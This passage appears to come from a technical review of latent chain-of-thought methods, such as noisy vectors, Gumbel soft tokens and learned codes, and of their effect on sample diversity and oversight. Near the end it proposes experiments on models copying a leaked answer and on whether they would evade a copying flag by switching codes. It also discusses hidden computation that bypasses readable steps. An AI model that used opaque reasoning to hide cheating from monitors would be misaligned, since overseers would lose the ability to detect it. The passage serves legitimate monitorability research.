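A program that adds Gaussian noise of known width can calculate how likely each altered thought was, and a training method can use that number. But the number doesn't reflect the model's confidence in the thought, because the noise has the same width whether that confidence is high or low, so it would be useless for ranking runs. Tu and colleagues point out that even NF-CoT's exact probabilities don't measure correctness.

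In *Dropout-GRPO*, Jung (2026) trains a model without needing probabilities for its thoughts. Each run uses one dropout mask for all six latent steps, and the program saves the random seed so it can recreate the mask when it updates the model. Once the mask is fixed, the question and the weights determine the thoughts, so only the answer tokens need probabilities. Training adjusts those probabilities, and the gradients flow back through the thoughts to the weights.

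Jung tested this on a Coconut version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 32 runs per problem. GRPO without dropout left GSM8K accuracy unchanged at 27.29 percent. With dropout, accuracy rose to an average of 29.01 percent over three training runs. The experiment shows that noise can supply a training signal that identical runs lack, but the gain is hard to interpret. The training data included 1,319 problems from GSM-Hard, which consists of the GSM8K test questions with larger numbers, so some of the improvement may come from practice on near-copies of the test. Accuracy also rose by two to three points on two other sets of word problems. Before conversion to latent reasoning, the base model scored 62.47 percent on GSM8K by writing text.

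You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, estimate the missing probability instead. Their method, SLPO, runs the network several times from the same earlier thoughts with different dropout masks, which gives a small cloud of possible next thoughts. It then treats the cloud as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and scores the thought h that the run actually took:

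log p(h) = −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − |h − μ|² / (2σ²)

Here d is the number of coordinates. A thought near the middle of the cloud gets a high score. Training moves the middle of the cloud towards that thought if the run ended in a right answer, and away from it if the answer was wrong. The true distribution under dropout needn't be a bell curve, and training is guaranteed to improve the expected reward only when the estimate is close enough to the true distribution.

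SLPO raised coverage at 8 and at 16 runs in all twelve combinations of two latent methods, two base models and three sets of arithmetic problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, coverage of GSM8K at 16 runs rose from 49.1 to 51.6 percent. The largest gain, from 45.0 to 57.1 percent at 8 runs, was for Coconut on Llama with an easier set. SLPO also teaches the model when to stop thinking and allows up to twelve thoughts instead of six, so part of the improvement could come from more computation. After training, CODI on GPT-2 used nearly twelve thoughts per GSM8K problem. But CODI on Llama averaged only 6.3, and its coverage at 16 runs still rose from 67.5 to 70.3 percent, while the accuracy of a single run without dropout barely changed. In that case at least, training seems to have improved the alternative lines of thought more than the main one.

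NF-CoT needs no such estimate. Tu and colleagues applied GRPO to its thoughts and answers together, rewarding programs that passed their tests, and average accuracy over five sets of coding problems rose from 68.8 to 70.1 percent. Coverage also rose at every sample size up to 128. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens often makes a model better at producing its most likely solution and worse at finding others, and in their comparison it left large-sample coverage no higher than the untrained model's. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which trains a diffusion-based reasoner, likewise reports that exploring in latent space reduces this loss of variety.

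### How much coverage noise adds

In the simplest test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut. They then applied dropout at the training rate during its six latent thoughts and sampled up to 32 runs for each problem in the GSM8K test set.

| Runs per problem | Coverage (%) | Correct runs, on average | Different answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 38.7 | 1.24 | 1.72 |
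| 16 | 42.6 | 4.95 | 2.62 |
| 32 | 44.4 | 9.84 | 3.17 |

Noise makes a single run slightly less accurate than the undisturbed model. With more runs, coverage passes the undisturbed model's accuracy, and with 32 runs it also passes the accuracy of one written chain of thought from GPT-2.

If every problem had the same 31 percent chance of a right answer on each independent run, the chance of failing 16 times in a row would be 0.69 to the power of 16, or about 0.3 percent, and 16 runs would solve 99.7 percent of the problems at least once. The observed figure is 42.6 percent, so the 31 percent must be an average over very different problems. The model was wrong every time on 57.4 percent of the problems, so all the correct runs, an average of 4.95 per problem, came from the other 42.6 percent. Dividing 4.95 by 0.426 gives 11.6, which means the model was right in almost 12 of 16 runs, on average,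 on the problems it solved at least once.

More noisy runs hardly helped on most of the problems that Coconut got wrong. Going from 16 to 32 runs added 1.8 points, or about one in thirty of the problems still unsolved after 16 runs. If each of those problems had been even 5 percent likely to be solved per run, the extra 16 runs would have solved more than half of them. Their typical chance per run must be well below 1 percent.

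Some of this would happen with text too, because a model that can't do a problem will fail however it samples. A fair test therefore needs a baseline that reasons in text. You et al. provide one for GPT-2 on the same problems, comparing Coconut with a model that answers directly and one that writes out its steps.

| How the model reasons | One run without sampling (%) | Coverage with four runs (%) | Decoding steps for four runs, with one direct answer as 1 |
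|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 16.5 | 22.3 | 4 |
| Latent thoughts (Coconut) | 34.0 | 46.7 | 24 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 50.7 | About 120 |

Coconut gained 12.7 points from sampling and the written model gained 7.8. Coconut started lower and had more room to improve, but its net gain was also larger as a share of the problems missed at first (19 percent against 14). On this evidence, adding noise to the vectors produces right answers at least as readily as token sampling does. Written reasoning still covers more problems overall, and the comparison may also favor the latent model because You and colleagues tuned its noise to give the highest coverage. Although four latent runs take less compute than one written run, their 46.7 percent assumes a selector that always picks the right answer when one of the runs produces it, whereas the written model's 42.9 percent needs no selector.

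More noise isn't always better. You and colleagues found that coverage peaked at moderate diversity for both dropout and Gaussian noise. They measured diversity as one minus the cosine of the angle between the thought vectors from two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. At its best setting, dropout covered more problems than Gaussian noise at nearly every number of runs, but beyond the peak its coverage fell sharply while that of Gaussian noise held up. They explain this with two-dimensional maps of the thoughts for one easy question and one hard one. Dropout moved the thoughts in a particular direction, which could carry them to a distant right answer, while Gaussian noise scattered them around the original. Two questions are too few to establish this explanation, and maps of this kind distort distances.

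The benefit also varies widely between models. Latent-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for latent reasoning, solved 44.5 percent of GSM8K without noise. With dropout, coverage reached 58.5 percent at 8 runs and 64.9 percent at 16. Render-of-Thought, which learns its latent thoughts from pictures of written reasoning, gained almost nothing. On MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems, its 4-billion-parameter version went from 20.3 to 22.0 percent at 16 runs, or about eight more problems. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the small gain, because the same model went only from 37.5 to 39.7 percent on GSM8K. You et al. count these results as consistent gains across architectures and sizes. Both models did improve, but a developer relying on dropout for alternatives would get many from Latent-SFT and hardly any from Render-of-Thought.

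Learned distributions do better, though on a different kind of task. Tu and colleagues drew up to 128 samples from NF-CoT, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Coverage rose from 72.1 to 87.5 percent on one set of programming problems and from 78.3 to 97.5 percent on another. LaDiR, trained on the same base model, rose from 73.2 to 90.2 percent on the second set. However, Tu and colleagues also sampled the tokens of each answer, and each answer is a whole program with many choices left to make. On the second set, the unmodified base model gained 16.5 points from token sampling alone, compared with 19.2 for NF-CoT. The coverage curves therefore can't show how much of NF-CoT's variety comes from its thoughts.

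### Another line of thought, or a damaged copy

All these numbers could arise even if noise produces no new lines of thought. The model may have one line of thought per problem, and noise may raise coverage by perturbing it in ways that sometimes correct a mistake.

Maya's problem shows why we can't answer this objection by measuring coverage. Run A multiplies the boxes first and run B first takes eight pens out of one box, so they follow different lines of thought, but both end in 28. Run C follows the same line as A but makes one multiplication error and ends in 26. If noise turns C into A, coverage rises, though only the arithmetic has changed. Coverage stays the same if noise turns A into B, which is a new approach. Someone who only wants right answers may not care about this difference, but an overseer should, because a faulty or dishonest way of reaching an answer will only come to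 light if the samples include different ways of reasoning.

Counting different answers doesn't show whether noise yields useful alternatives either. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed each thought with increasing proportions of random noise and drew five runs per problem. With no added noise, the runs gave 1.86 different answers on average and covered 39.2 percent of the problems. With 60 percent noise, they gave 2.56 different answers but covered only 20.3 percent, because the noise was producing variety by breaking the reasoning. Replacing a fifth of each thought with noise changed coverage by only half a percentage point and left the most common answer the same on 76 percent of problems. This fits the sceptic's view that small disturbances don't change the line of thought and large ones destroy it.

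When Wang and colleagues replaced the thoughts entirely with noise, the five runs still covered 12.6 percent of the problems. The model apparently didn't need its latent thoughts for those problems, so varying them couldn't have revealed an alternative way of reasoning. Coverage fell too far for this to be true of most problems. In You and colleagues' comparison, four attempts raised the direct-answer model's coverage by 5.8 points, even though it has no intermediate steps to vary. Some of Coconut's 12.7-point gain may likewise come from repeated guessing at the answer.

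*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compares the next steps and final answers that latent and written runs lead to from different points in the reasoning. The latent runs varied more in both, and their coverage at 100 samples was over 20 percent higher. The variation in next steps is harder to explain if, as the sceptic holds, noise only damages the ends of runs. But the study also reports signs that latent reasoning prunes its options as it goes, so that few distinct possibilities survive, and it notes that varied outcomes don't ensure that the runs can be combined into a right answer.

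*Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) seems to find the reverse. In its model, sampled runs start close together and move steadily apart, on arithmetic and on logic puzzles. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns the conclusions the thoughts lead to, while this one concerns the distance between vectors. Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still produce the same next step. Measures of distance therefore overstate the number of lines of thought, and nobody has established by how much.

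NF-CoT provides the most direct evidence that sampled thoughts can carry different approaches, because the approach a program takes is visible in its code. Asked for a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, the model produced three correct programs from three sampled sets of thoughts. One kept the last three values in variables, one built a list of all the values, and one used recursion with a stored table. When Tu and colleagues translated the thoughts into text, each translation roughly described the method the program then used. They chose these examples as illustrations, but they also compared the structure of correct programs on four randomly selected problems, ignoring variable names and formatting. Similarity between programs for the same problem averaged 0.469 for NF-CoT and 0.548 for the base model, which sampled its tokens at the same temperature.

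Most of that difference came from one problem, checking whether a date is valid. The base model nearly always split the date into parts and tested each part, while NF-CoT also used pattern matching, error handling and a date library. On the other three problems, the similarity scores differed by less than 0.02. NF-CoT was also trained on a large set of coding examples that the base model hadn't seen, which could have taught it more ways to write a program whether or not its thoughts were random.

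To separate the effect of the thoughts from that of token sampling, Tu and colleagues also sampled a set of thoughts, added increasingly strong noise to it, and had the model always write its most probable next token. At the strongest setting, the thoughts bore almost no resemblance to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.116. The share of programs identical to the version written without added noise fell from 97 to 28 percent, but the share that passed the tests fell only from 86.0 to 83.6 percent. They conclude that the thoughts control which solution the model writes but have little effect on whether it works. That supports the idea that adding noise can produce alternatives. It could also mean that the model does much of its problem-solving while writing the program, and that the thoughts mainly affect the style of the solution. This would fit the base model's 78.2 percent on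 the same problems without latent thoughts.

These results suggest that the answer depends on the model. In Coconut with dropout, most of the measured effect looks like variation around one attempt, with some useful corrections. In NF-CoT, the sampled thoughts sometimes select a different method, but the model was trained on written reasoning, which gave it a distribution to sample from. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on competition mathematics, where Gumbel noise lowered single-run accuracy but raised coverage at 64 runs well above the score without noise.

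To settle the question, an experiment would have to record the route each run takes as well as its answer. Researchers could write problems with two valid routes that pass through different numbers. In Maya's problem, for example, run A goes through 36 and run B goes through 4 and 24. They would train two models from the same base, one to write out both routes and one to follow them in latent thoughts, and adjust the sampling until single runs of each were equally accurate. The latent model would always write its most probable answer, so that any difference between its runs would come from the thoughts. Probes trained to detect the intermediate numbers would show which route each run had taken. Researchers could check the probes by swapping thoughts between runs. A run given the thought for 4 in place of the thought for 36 should continue along the other route. If noisy latent runs changed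 routes about as often as written runs, and the changes led to correct answers on problems that the run without noise got wrong, noise would be producing real alternatives. If the noisy runs kept to one route and differed only in their arithmetic, the sceptic would be right.

A version of the experiment for oversight would make one of the routes unacceptable. The prompt could contain a leaked answer that the model is told to ignore, so that a run can reach the right answer either by working it out or by copying. Coverage would be the same for both routes. The experimenters would count how many runs it takes before one copies, both for the model that reasons in latent vectors and for the one that reasons in text, using the probes to detect copying in the vectors.

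## Whether restoring a random discrete choice restores what token sampling gave

When a model samples a token, it picks one option and drops the rest. Adding noise to a latent vector makes runs differ but doesn't force that choice. Several groups have tried to restore it. Some randomize soft tokens, so each step is still a mixture of words, but the mixture differs between runs. Others have the model pick exactly one code from a finite learned list at each step. Only the codes form a discrete bottleneck, because a mixture can carry much more information than the identity of one item.

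As with added noise, nearly all the experiments measure accuracy or coverage on mathematics, so they bear on oversight only indirectly.

### Drawing a token with noise

A program can draw a token by adding a random number g(i) to the logarithm of each token's probability and taking the token with the highest total:

winner = argmax [log p(i) + g(i)]

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. To produce one, the program picks u at random between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u). This method, called the Gumbel-max trick, chooses token i with probability exactly p(i).

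Token i has the highest total with probability p(i). If E(i) stands for −log u(i), then g(i) = −log E(i) and the total for token i is log(p(i)/E(i)), so the token with the highest total is the one with the smallest E(i)/p(i). E(i) follows the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for a random event such as a radioactive decay, and E(i)/p(i) is the wait for an event that happens at an average rate of p(i). Among several independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Here the rates are probabilities that add up to one, so the chance is p(i).

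Suppose that at the start of Maya's problem the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "3" (the start of 3 × 12), 0.3 to "12" (the start of 12 − 8) and 0.1 to "8".

| First token | p | log p | Noise | Total | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.1 | −0.41 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.4 | −2.70 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

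Here the model picks "12", so it first takes eight pens out of one box, as in run B. With different noise, it would usually have started with "3".

Taking the maximum is awkward for training. A small change in p usually leaves the winner the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Gumbel-softmax replaces the maximum with a softmax over the same totals:

y(i) = exp([log p(i) + g(i)]/τ) / sum over j of exp([log p(j) + g(j)]/τ)

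The last two columns of the table show the result. The next input is a weighted average of the token embeddings, and the temperature τ sets how close the weights come to a single choice. Changing τ never changes how the tokens rank by weight, so the token with the largest weight is always the Gumbel-max winner. Each token therefore has the largest weight with the same probability that ordinary sampling would have drawn it.

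Straight-through estimation goes one step further and feeds the network a real choice. Let w be the winner written as a list, here (0, 1, 0), and let sg(...) mark a quantity that training treats as a constant. The program passes on

z = y + sg(w − y)

In the forward pass, the two y terms cancel and the network receives only "12". In the backward pass, the gradient flows through y as if the network had received the mixture. The gradient is therefore only an approximation, but the bottleneck stays intact during training.

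### Models mostly follow the heaviest word

Soft tokens without noise lose most of their variety. In *TARPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct up to 32 times on each problem in five mathematics sets. With written reasoning, single runs averaged 48.9 percent accuracy, and coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one run, reached 80.6 percent. With plain soft tokens, average accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.8 percent, but coverage was only 54.4 percent.

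On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, coverage was 92.9 percent with text and 37.4 percent with soft tokens. Random guessing among four options would almost certainly hit the right answer within 32 tries, so high coverage on this set doesn't require much ability. The low figure shows how rarely the answer changed from one soft-token run to another.

TARPO adds a small router that randomly decides at each step whether the model samples an ordinary token or passes on a soft one. After reinforcement learning on this mixed reasoning, coverage of the mathematics sets averaged 82.8 percent, compared with 81.7 percent after the same kind of training on text alone. Every routing decision has a probability, and the text steps stay readable.

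Experiments at Baidu suggest why plain soft tokens add so little. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* covers almost a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B on competition problems, comparing what the model predicted next when given the full soft token, only its heaviest word, or only its second-heaviest. The full soft token and the heaviest word led to nearly identical predictions, but the second-heaviest word often led to completely different ones.

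Another test used mixtures of 60 percent of one word and 40 percent of another with a different meaning. Projecting the states of successive layers onto the vocabulary showed that traces of both words grew over the first two or three layers, after which the heavier word dominated. The network seems to discard the alternative within a single step.

This creates a feedback loop in which the model keeps following its own most likely word, much like always choosing the top token. Average scores on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks fit this account for two of the three 32-billion-parameter models.

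| Model | Text, top token each time | Text, sampled | Soft tokens, no noise | Soft tokens, Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Gumbel noise improved soft tokens on all three models, but it beat sampled text by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The experimenters tried seven temperatures before settling on 0.5, which may explain part of that gain. The math behind Gumbel noise also implies a result close to sampled text. If the model mostly follows the word with the most weight, and each word has the most weight as often as sampling would draw it, then adding the noise mostly restores ordinary sampling.

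Like the similar test in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, these results support reading the heaviest word at each step, at least in models that learned only from ordinary text. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* attributes models' reliance on that word partly to the transformer design. But in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) show in theory how continuous tokens can let a model track several lines of reasoning in parallel, so the design apparently permits such a model even if training on text doesn't produce one.

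### Reinforcement learning on random soft tokens

Reinforcement learning needs a probability for each step, and the methods differ in how they compute it. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* adds Gaussian noise to the averaged embedding. Like SLPO, it scores the result with a Gaussian density, which it centers on the embedding without noise.

*SofT-GRPO* raises an objection to this. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so many different changes in the word probabilities would produce the same shift in the embedding. If a shifted thought leads to a right answer, training can't tell which words deserve the credit. SofT-GRPO therefore adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, where each word has its own random number, and uses the density of that noise:

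log p = sum over i of [−g(i) − exp(−g(i))]

Training holds the noisy total fixed while changing log p(i), so the implied noise changes. It pushes each word's log-probability by 1 − exp(−g(i)) times the run's advantage. In the example, a rewarded run pushes "12" up by 0.70 and "3" up by 0.10, and pushes "8" down by 0.49.

*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, which treats the sampled weights as a soft label and pushes each word's log-probability up in proportion to its weight. At τ = 1, the pushes would be 0.38, 0.58 and 0.04. If one word has all the weight, this becomes the usual rule for text.

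Both groups compared their models with the same models trained by GRPO on written reasoning. The figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems for SofT-GRPO and six for LEPO.

| Method and base model | Accuracy after text training | Accuracy after soft training | Coverage at 32 after text training | Coverage at 32 after soft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SofT-GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.3 | 61.4 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
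| SofT-GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 32.6 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| SofT-GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.7 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| LEPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6 | 36.1 | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| LEPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 29.8 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| LEPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 45.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Coverage improved by about two or three points in every row. So random soft tokens do restore variety and a trainable probability, and by this measure they work at least as well as text. To isolate the effect of the randomness, Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with soft tokens but no noise. Accuracy was 42.8 percent and coverage 62.1 percent, so noise added 2.5 points to accuracy and 7.4 to coverage.

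The models in LEPO are only partly latent. The Qwen models think in soft tokens for the first 64 steps, and the Llama model for the first 32. They then write the rest of the solution as ordinary text, and much of their variety comes from sampling that text. Zhou and colleagues also chose these lengths using MATH500, one of the six benchmarks in the averages.

SofT-GRPO uses soft tokens throughout its reasoning, but it evidently works best when they are almost ordinary tokens. At its temperature of 0.1, one of two equally likely words gets more than 95 percent of the weight in about 85 percent of draws, compared with about 37 percent at a temperature of 0.5. Training collapsed when the experimenters raised the temperature to 0.25. They attribute this to inputs too far from anything the model saw in pretraining.

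*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* supports the same conclusion. It trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with text or with noisy soft tokens, then tested several ways of running each one. Models trained on soft tokens generally did best when they went back to writing ordinary text. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on one set of mathematics problems had 82.2 percent coverage on MATH-500, about the same as before training (82.0), while training on text lowered coverage to 78.7. However, its accuracy when it always chose the top token was lower, at 44.5 percent against 49.1.

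The difference was larger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Text training on grade-school problems cut its MATH-500 accuracy from 44.4 to 20.2 percent, while soft training left it nearly unchanged at 44.7 percent.

A developer could therefore use continuous thoughts only during training and release a model that reasons in text. Best-of-N, process reward models and tree search would then work as before. The accuracy scores don't show whether training on mixtures changes what the model uses its words for, so someone would still have to check that the text means what it appears to mean.

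### When two correct paths average to neither

Models that learn to use mixtures can fail differently, by averaging options that only work separately. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards runs of Maya's problem that start with either "3" or "12", until each first token has a probability of one half. A text model picks one and continues. A plain soft token would be the midpoint between the two embeddings, and the network may have no sensible way to continue from there. Similarly, a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but averaging the two routes leads into it.

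*Latent-GRPO* gives this argument and a remedy. The conflict is worst at the first latent step, when all runs share only the question. If several runs are correct, the method lets only the one with the highest average log-probability update that step. The others still influence later steps, where their paths have already separated. *Latent-GRPO* doesn't measure whether the averaged states were invalid, but it does test training without the remedy. On easy problems, the model improved less and training was less stable. On harder problems, training became severely unstable, and did so earlier.

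The remedy could have a cost for an overseer, because it trains the model towards one opening move even when several are sound.

*Latent-GRPO* also objects to the update rule in SofT-GRPO. In the example, the update pushed "8" down after a successful run because its noise was negative. That isn't obviously a mistake, since the noise had also reduced the share of "8" in the mixture that succeeded. But when *Latent-GRPO* shifted all the noise to positive values, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged apart from some clipping of extreme values, training stayed stable. Without the shift, performance eventually collapsed. The shifted version no longer has an exact probability for each thought. It uses a number that the paper calls a surrogate, which works for training but doesn't measure how likely the step was.

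With both changes, a latent version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.7 percent on four hard test sets, against 37.5 percent for GRPO on text, and its reasoning was about a third as long. Training the same latent model with SofT-GRPO lowered its score from 27.0 to 24.4 percent, so a method that works on text models doesn't work from every starting point.

Coverage differed even more. With 64 noisy runs, the latent model solved 14 or 15 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, depending on the noise level, while the text model solved 7 with 64 samples. But the text model's single-run accuracy was 16.6 percent, or about 5 problems, so the extra samples added only about 2. Training had apparently removed most of the variety in its outputs, which makes it a weak standard for what token sampling can do.

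### Drawing several tokens and merging them

*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws K tokens independently from the model's probabilities at each step, then combines their embeddings and passes on the result. The probability of the step is the product of the K token probabilities, so no noise density or surrogate is needed.

With K = 2 at the opening of Maya's problem, the chance of drawing "3" and then "12" is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The chance of drawing the same token twice is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and in those cases the step is an ordinary token. When the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, the step is therefore usually an ordinary token, and mixtures occur mainly where the probability is spread over several. A reader can print the K tokens drawn at every step, but the printout doesn't show how the network will combine them.

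If the program takes a plain average of the K drawn tokens, the possible steps also form a finite list. For K = 2 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the list has billions of entries, but a search could draw from it. By default, Tang and colleagues weight the drawn tokens by the model's probabilities, which adds continuous information, but they found that a plain average performed about as well.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, multiplex tokens had the best single-run accuracy on all six sets of mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 runs was about 55 percent with multiplex tokens and about 40 percent with reinforcement learning on text.

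Tang and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which complicates this comparison. Under that limit, the untrained model solved 15.7 percent of the 2024 AIME by writing text. *SofT-GRPO* gives 55.7 percent for the same model with a 32,768-token limit. Many text runs probably hit the shorter limit before reaching an answer, which would favor any method that reasons in fewer steps. The advantage might be smaller if every run could finish.

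### A vocabulary of learned codes

Vector quantization makes a real discrete choice. It replaces the network's vector h with the closest entry c in a codebook, a table of learned vectors, much as one rounds 3.14 to 3. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through trick again and passes on h + sg(c − h).

Rounding alone is discrete but not random, because the same h always gives the same code. Chang and colleagues add randomness by having the language model sample the codes. To make the codes, they render written solutions as images and compress each image with an encoder made for reading text, which yields one-eighth to one-twentieth as many vectors as the solution had tokens. They then replace each vector with a code from a codebook of 10,000 entries. Smaller codebooks lowered accuracy, and larger ones, up to 40,000 entries, did not improve it.

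The language model first learns to connect the codes with text, then to produce codes from a question, and finally improves through reinforcement learning. The table gives single-run accuracy for Qwen3-4B. CoLaR draws continuous thoughts from a learned distribution.

| How the model reasons | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | Average number of reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 27.4 | 9.2 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 0 |
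| CoLaR | 40.0 | 9.2 | 57.7 | 82.2 | 32 |
| Codes, before reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 13.7 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 5 |
| Codes, after reinforcement learning | 62.2 | 19.3 | 72.3 | 97.8 | 5 |
| Written steps | 83.1 | 52.3 | 82.9 | 98.5 | 105 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning works on codes, which supports the claim of Chang and colleagues that discrete thoughts are easier to train. Most of the benefit comes from rewarding right answers. On a version of the model that also takes images, that reward alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 48.0 to 59.6 percent. Accuracy reached 63.3 percent with an additional reward for codes whose decoded text leads a second model to the answer. The second model also sees the question, so it may sometimes trigger the reward by solving the problem itself.

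Written reasoning still scores much higher on the harder sets, and the text model in the table was not trained with reinforcement learning. The scores come from single runs, so they don't measure how much sampled runs differ or how many more problems repeated sampling would solve.

The gap is widest on GSM-Hard, where the numbers are large. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar loss in *Selective Latent Thinking* when they compressed pieces of written reasoning into single continuous vectors. Compressing arbitrary pieces cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7 to 17.3 percent, but accuracy fell only to 51.8 percent when they kept the numbers as text. A design that keeps precise values in text for accuracy would also let an overseer check those values.

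Chang and colleagues' decoder gives some access to the codes. It receives the codes but not the question, so it can't simply write a plausible solution to the problem. Its mistakes support this. It wrote about "Ethan" when the question was about Eliza's wages, and it turned meters into miles in a question about a runner, though the arithmetic led to the right answers. Such errors don't affect a mathematics score, and Chang and colleagues call them inconsequential, but an overseer may need to know which patient a dose was for or whose account a transfer came from. Even the correct parts may not faithfully describe what the model did.

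### How much a step can carry

The number of bits one step can pass on is a rough measure of how tight a bottleneck is. A choice from V options carries at most log₂ V bits.

| What passes to the next step | Most it could carry |
|---|---|
| One of 512 codes | 9 bits |
| One of 10,000 codes | 13 bits |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 17 bits |
| Five tokens with a 16-bit weight each | about 160 bits |
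| A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers | 65,536 bits |

The fourth row roughly describes SofT-GRPO, which keeps only the five most likely words at each step.

The differences grow over a whole problem. On GSM8K, Chang and colleagues' model uses about six or seven codes, which can carry at most 86 bits. The written solutions average 120 tokens, or about 2,000 bits, and six vectors of the size in the last row could carry nearly 400,000 bits. The codes therefore leave less room than the vectors for a long hidden plan.

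These are upper limits, and actual use can be much lower. A draw from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 carries about 1.3 bits on average, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Vectors don't use their full capacity either. Those in Xie and colleagues' experiment had room for every digit many times over, but the model still lost the numbers.

A tight bottleneck can also be unreadable. Someone who intercepts "code 317" knows which of 512 items the model chose but may have no idea what it means. The code could stand for multiplication after one code and for a comparison after another. Six codes in a row allow about 18 quadrillion combinations, too many for anyone to write a dictionary of whole thoughts. A finite list still helps an investigator, who can collect every use of code 317 and look for a pattern, or replace it and watch the effect. Both are harder with vectors that never repeat exactly.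 But opaque serial depth counts only readable text as a break in the chain, so by that measure reasoning through unreadable codes would be as opaque as reasoning through vectors.

### What can go around the bottleneck

A bottleneck constrains the reasoning only if the reasoning has to go through it, and some designs let it go around. HRPO, one of the methods that compete with TARPO, samples a token at each step and then blends its embedding with a continuous representation. Sampling makes runs differ and gives each token a probability, but someone who reads the tokens sees only part of what is passed to the next step.

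Information can also bypass the sampled code through attention, even when the program feeds back only a single code. At every layer, a transformer reads vectors that it computed at earlier positions. If the network works out 3 × 12 while reading the question, later positions can get the result from those vectors, whichever codes the model draws in between. The codes could then be little more than filler that gives the network extra positions to compute in. Researchers have built models that reason over meaningless filler tokens in roughly this way.

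The limit that Korbak and colleagues describe for text also applies to codes. When a problem requires a longer chain of dependent steps than the network's layers can perform, the model must pass some information through the codes. Shorter chains don't require this, and many benchmark problems may be short enough. On SVAMP, Qwen3-4B scored 69.4 percent with no reasoning steps and 72.3 percent with codes, so it could solve most of those problems without them. But on GSM8K, the codes raised its accuracy from 27.4 to 62.2 percent.

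If the program feeds back only the code, then the question and the list of codes determine everything else the network computes. An auditor who has these and the model can reproduce the run exactly. Even if nobody can read the codes, they are a complete record of the run, unlike the printed tokens in a design like HRPO.

### Separating choice from meaning

Researchers could extend the two-route experiment proposed for added noise by training four versions of one base model. One would reason in text, one in vectors with Gaussian noise, one in Gumbel soft tokens and one in codes. Besides the controls already described, the three non-text versions would use the same number of reasoning steps, and all four would have enough steps to finish reasoning.

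If the noisy vectors reached as many right answers by as many different routes as the codes did, variety wouldn't require a discrete choice. To test whether the probabilities track correctness, the experimenters could take pairs of runs on the same problem, one right and one wrong, and count how often the right run was more probable. They could test branching by forcing each of the five most likely codes in turn at the same step. Useful branches would differ in their calculations, not just their wording.

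Checking what the codes mean requires intervening on them. Experimenters could first replace all of a run's codes with random ones. If the answer stayed the same, the model didn't need the codes and was computing the answer elsewhere. They could then swap a single code between two runs and show people only the decoded text from before and after the swap. If those readers could predict how the answer would change, the codes would be serving a function close to that of words in a written chain of thought.

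The problems whose answers were leaked would make this experiment a test of oversight. If runs that copied the answer reliably used codes that honest runs avoided, an overseer could flag the copying without fully translating the codes. The experimenters would then have to train the model with that flag in place to see whether it stopped copying or only used other codes when it copied.

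## Whether a scorer can pick the better of several latent reasoning runs

Sampling sixteen latent runs helps only if a program can pick the right one to keep. It can vote among the answers, but voting doesn't use the latent thoughts and fails whenever most runs make the same mistake. Doing better requires a latent reward model, which scores the vectors themselves. Three groups have trained one, with gains ranging from barely measurable to clear. These gains are in accuracy, mostly on mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight.

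### How the scorer learns

As with text, the developer labels each thought in a run by finishing the run many times from that point. The label y is the share of these completions that reach the known answer. If 115 of 128 completions from run A's first thought on Maya's problem end in 28, that thought gets a label of 0.90. The developer then adds a small output layer, called a scoring head, and trains it to predict the labels.

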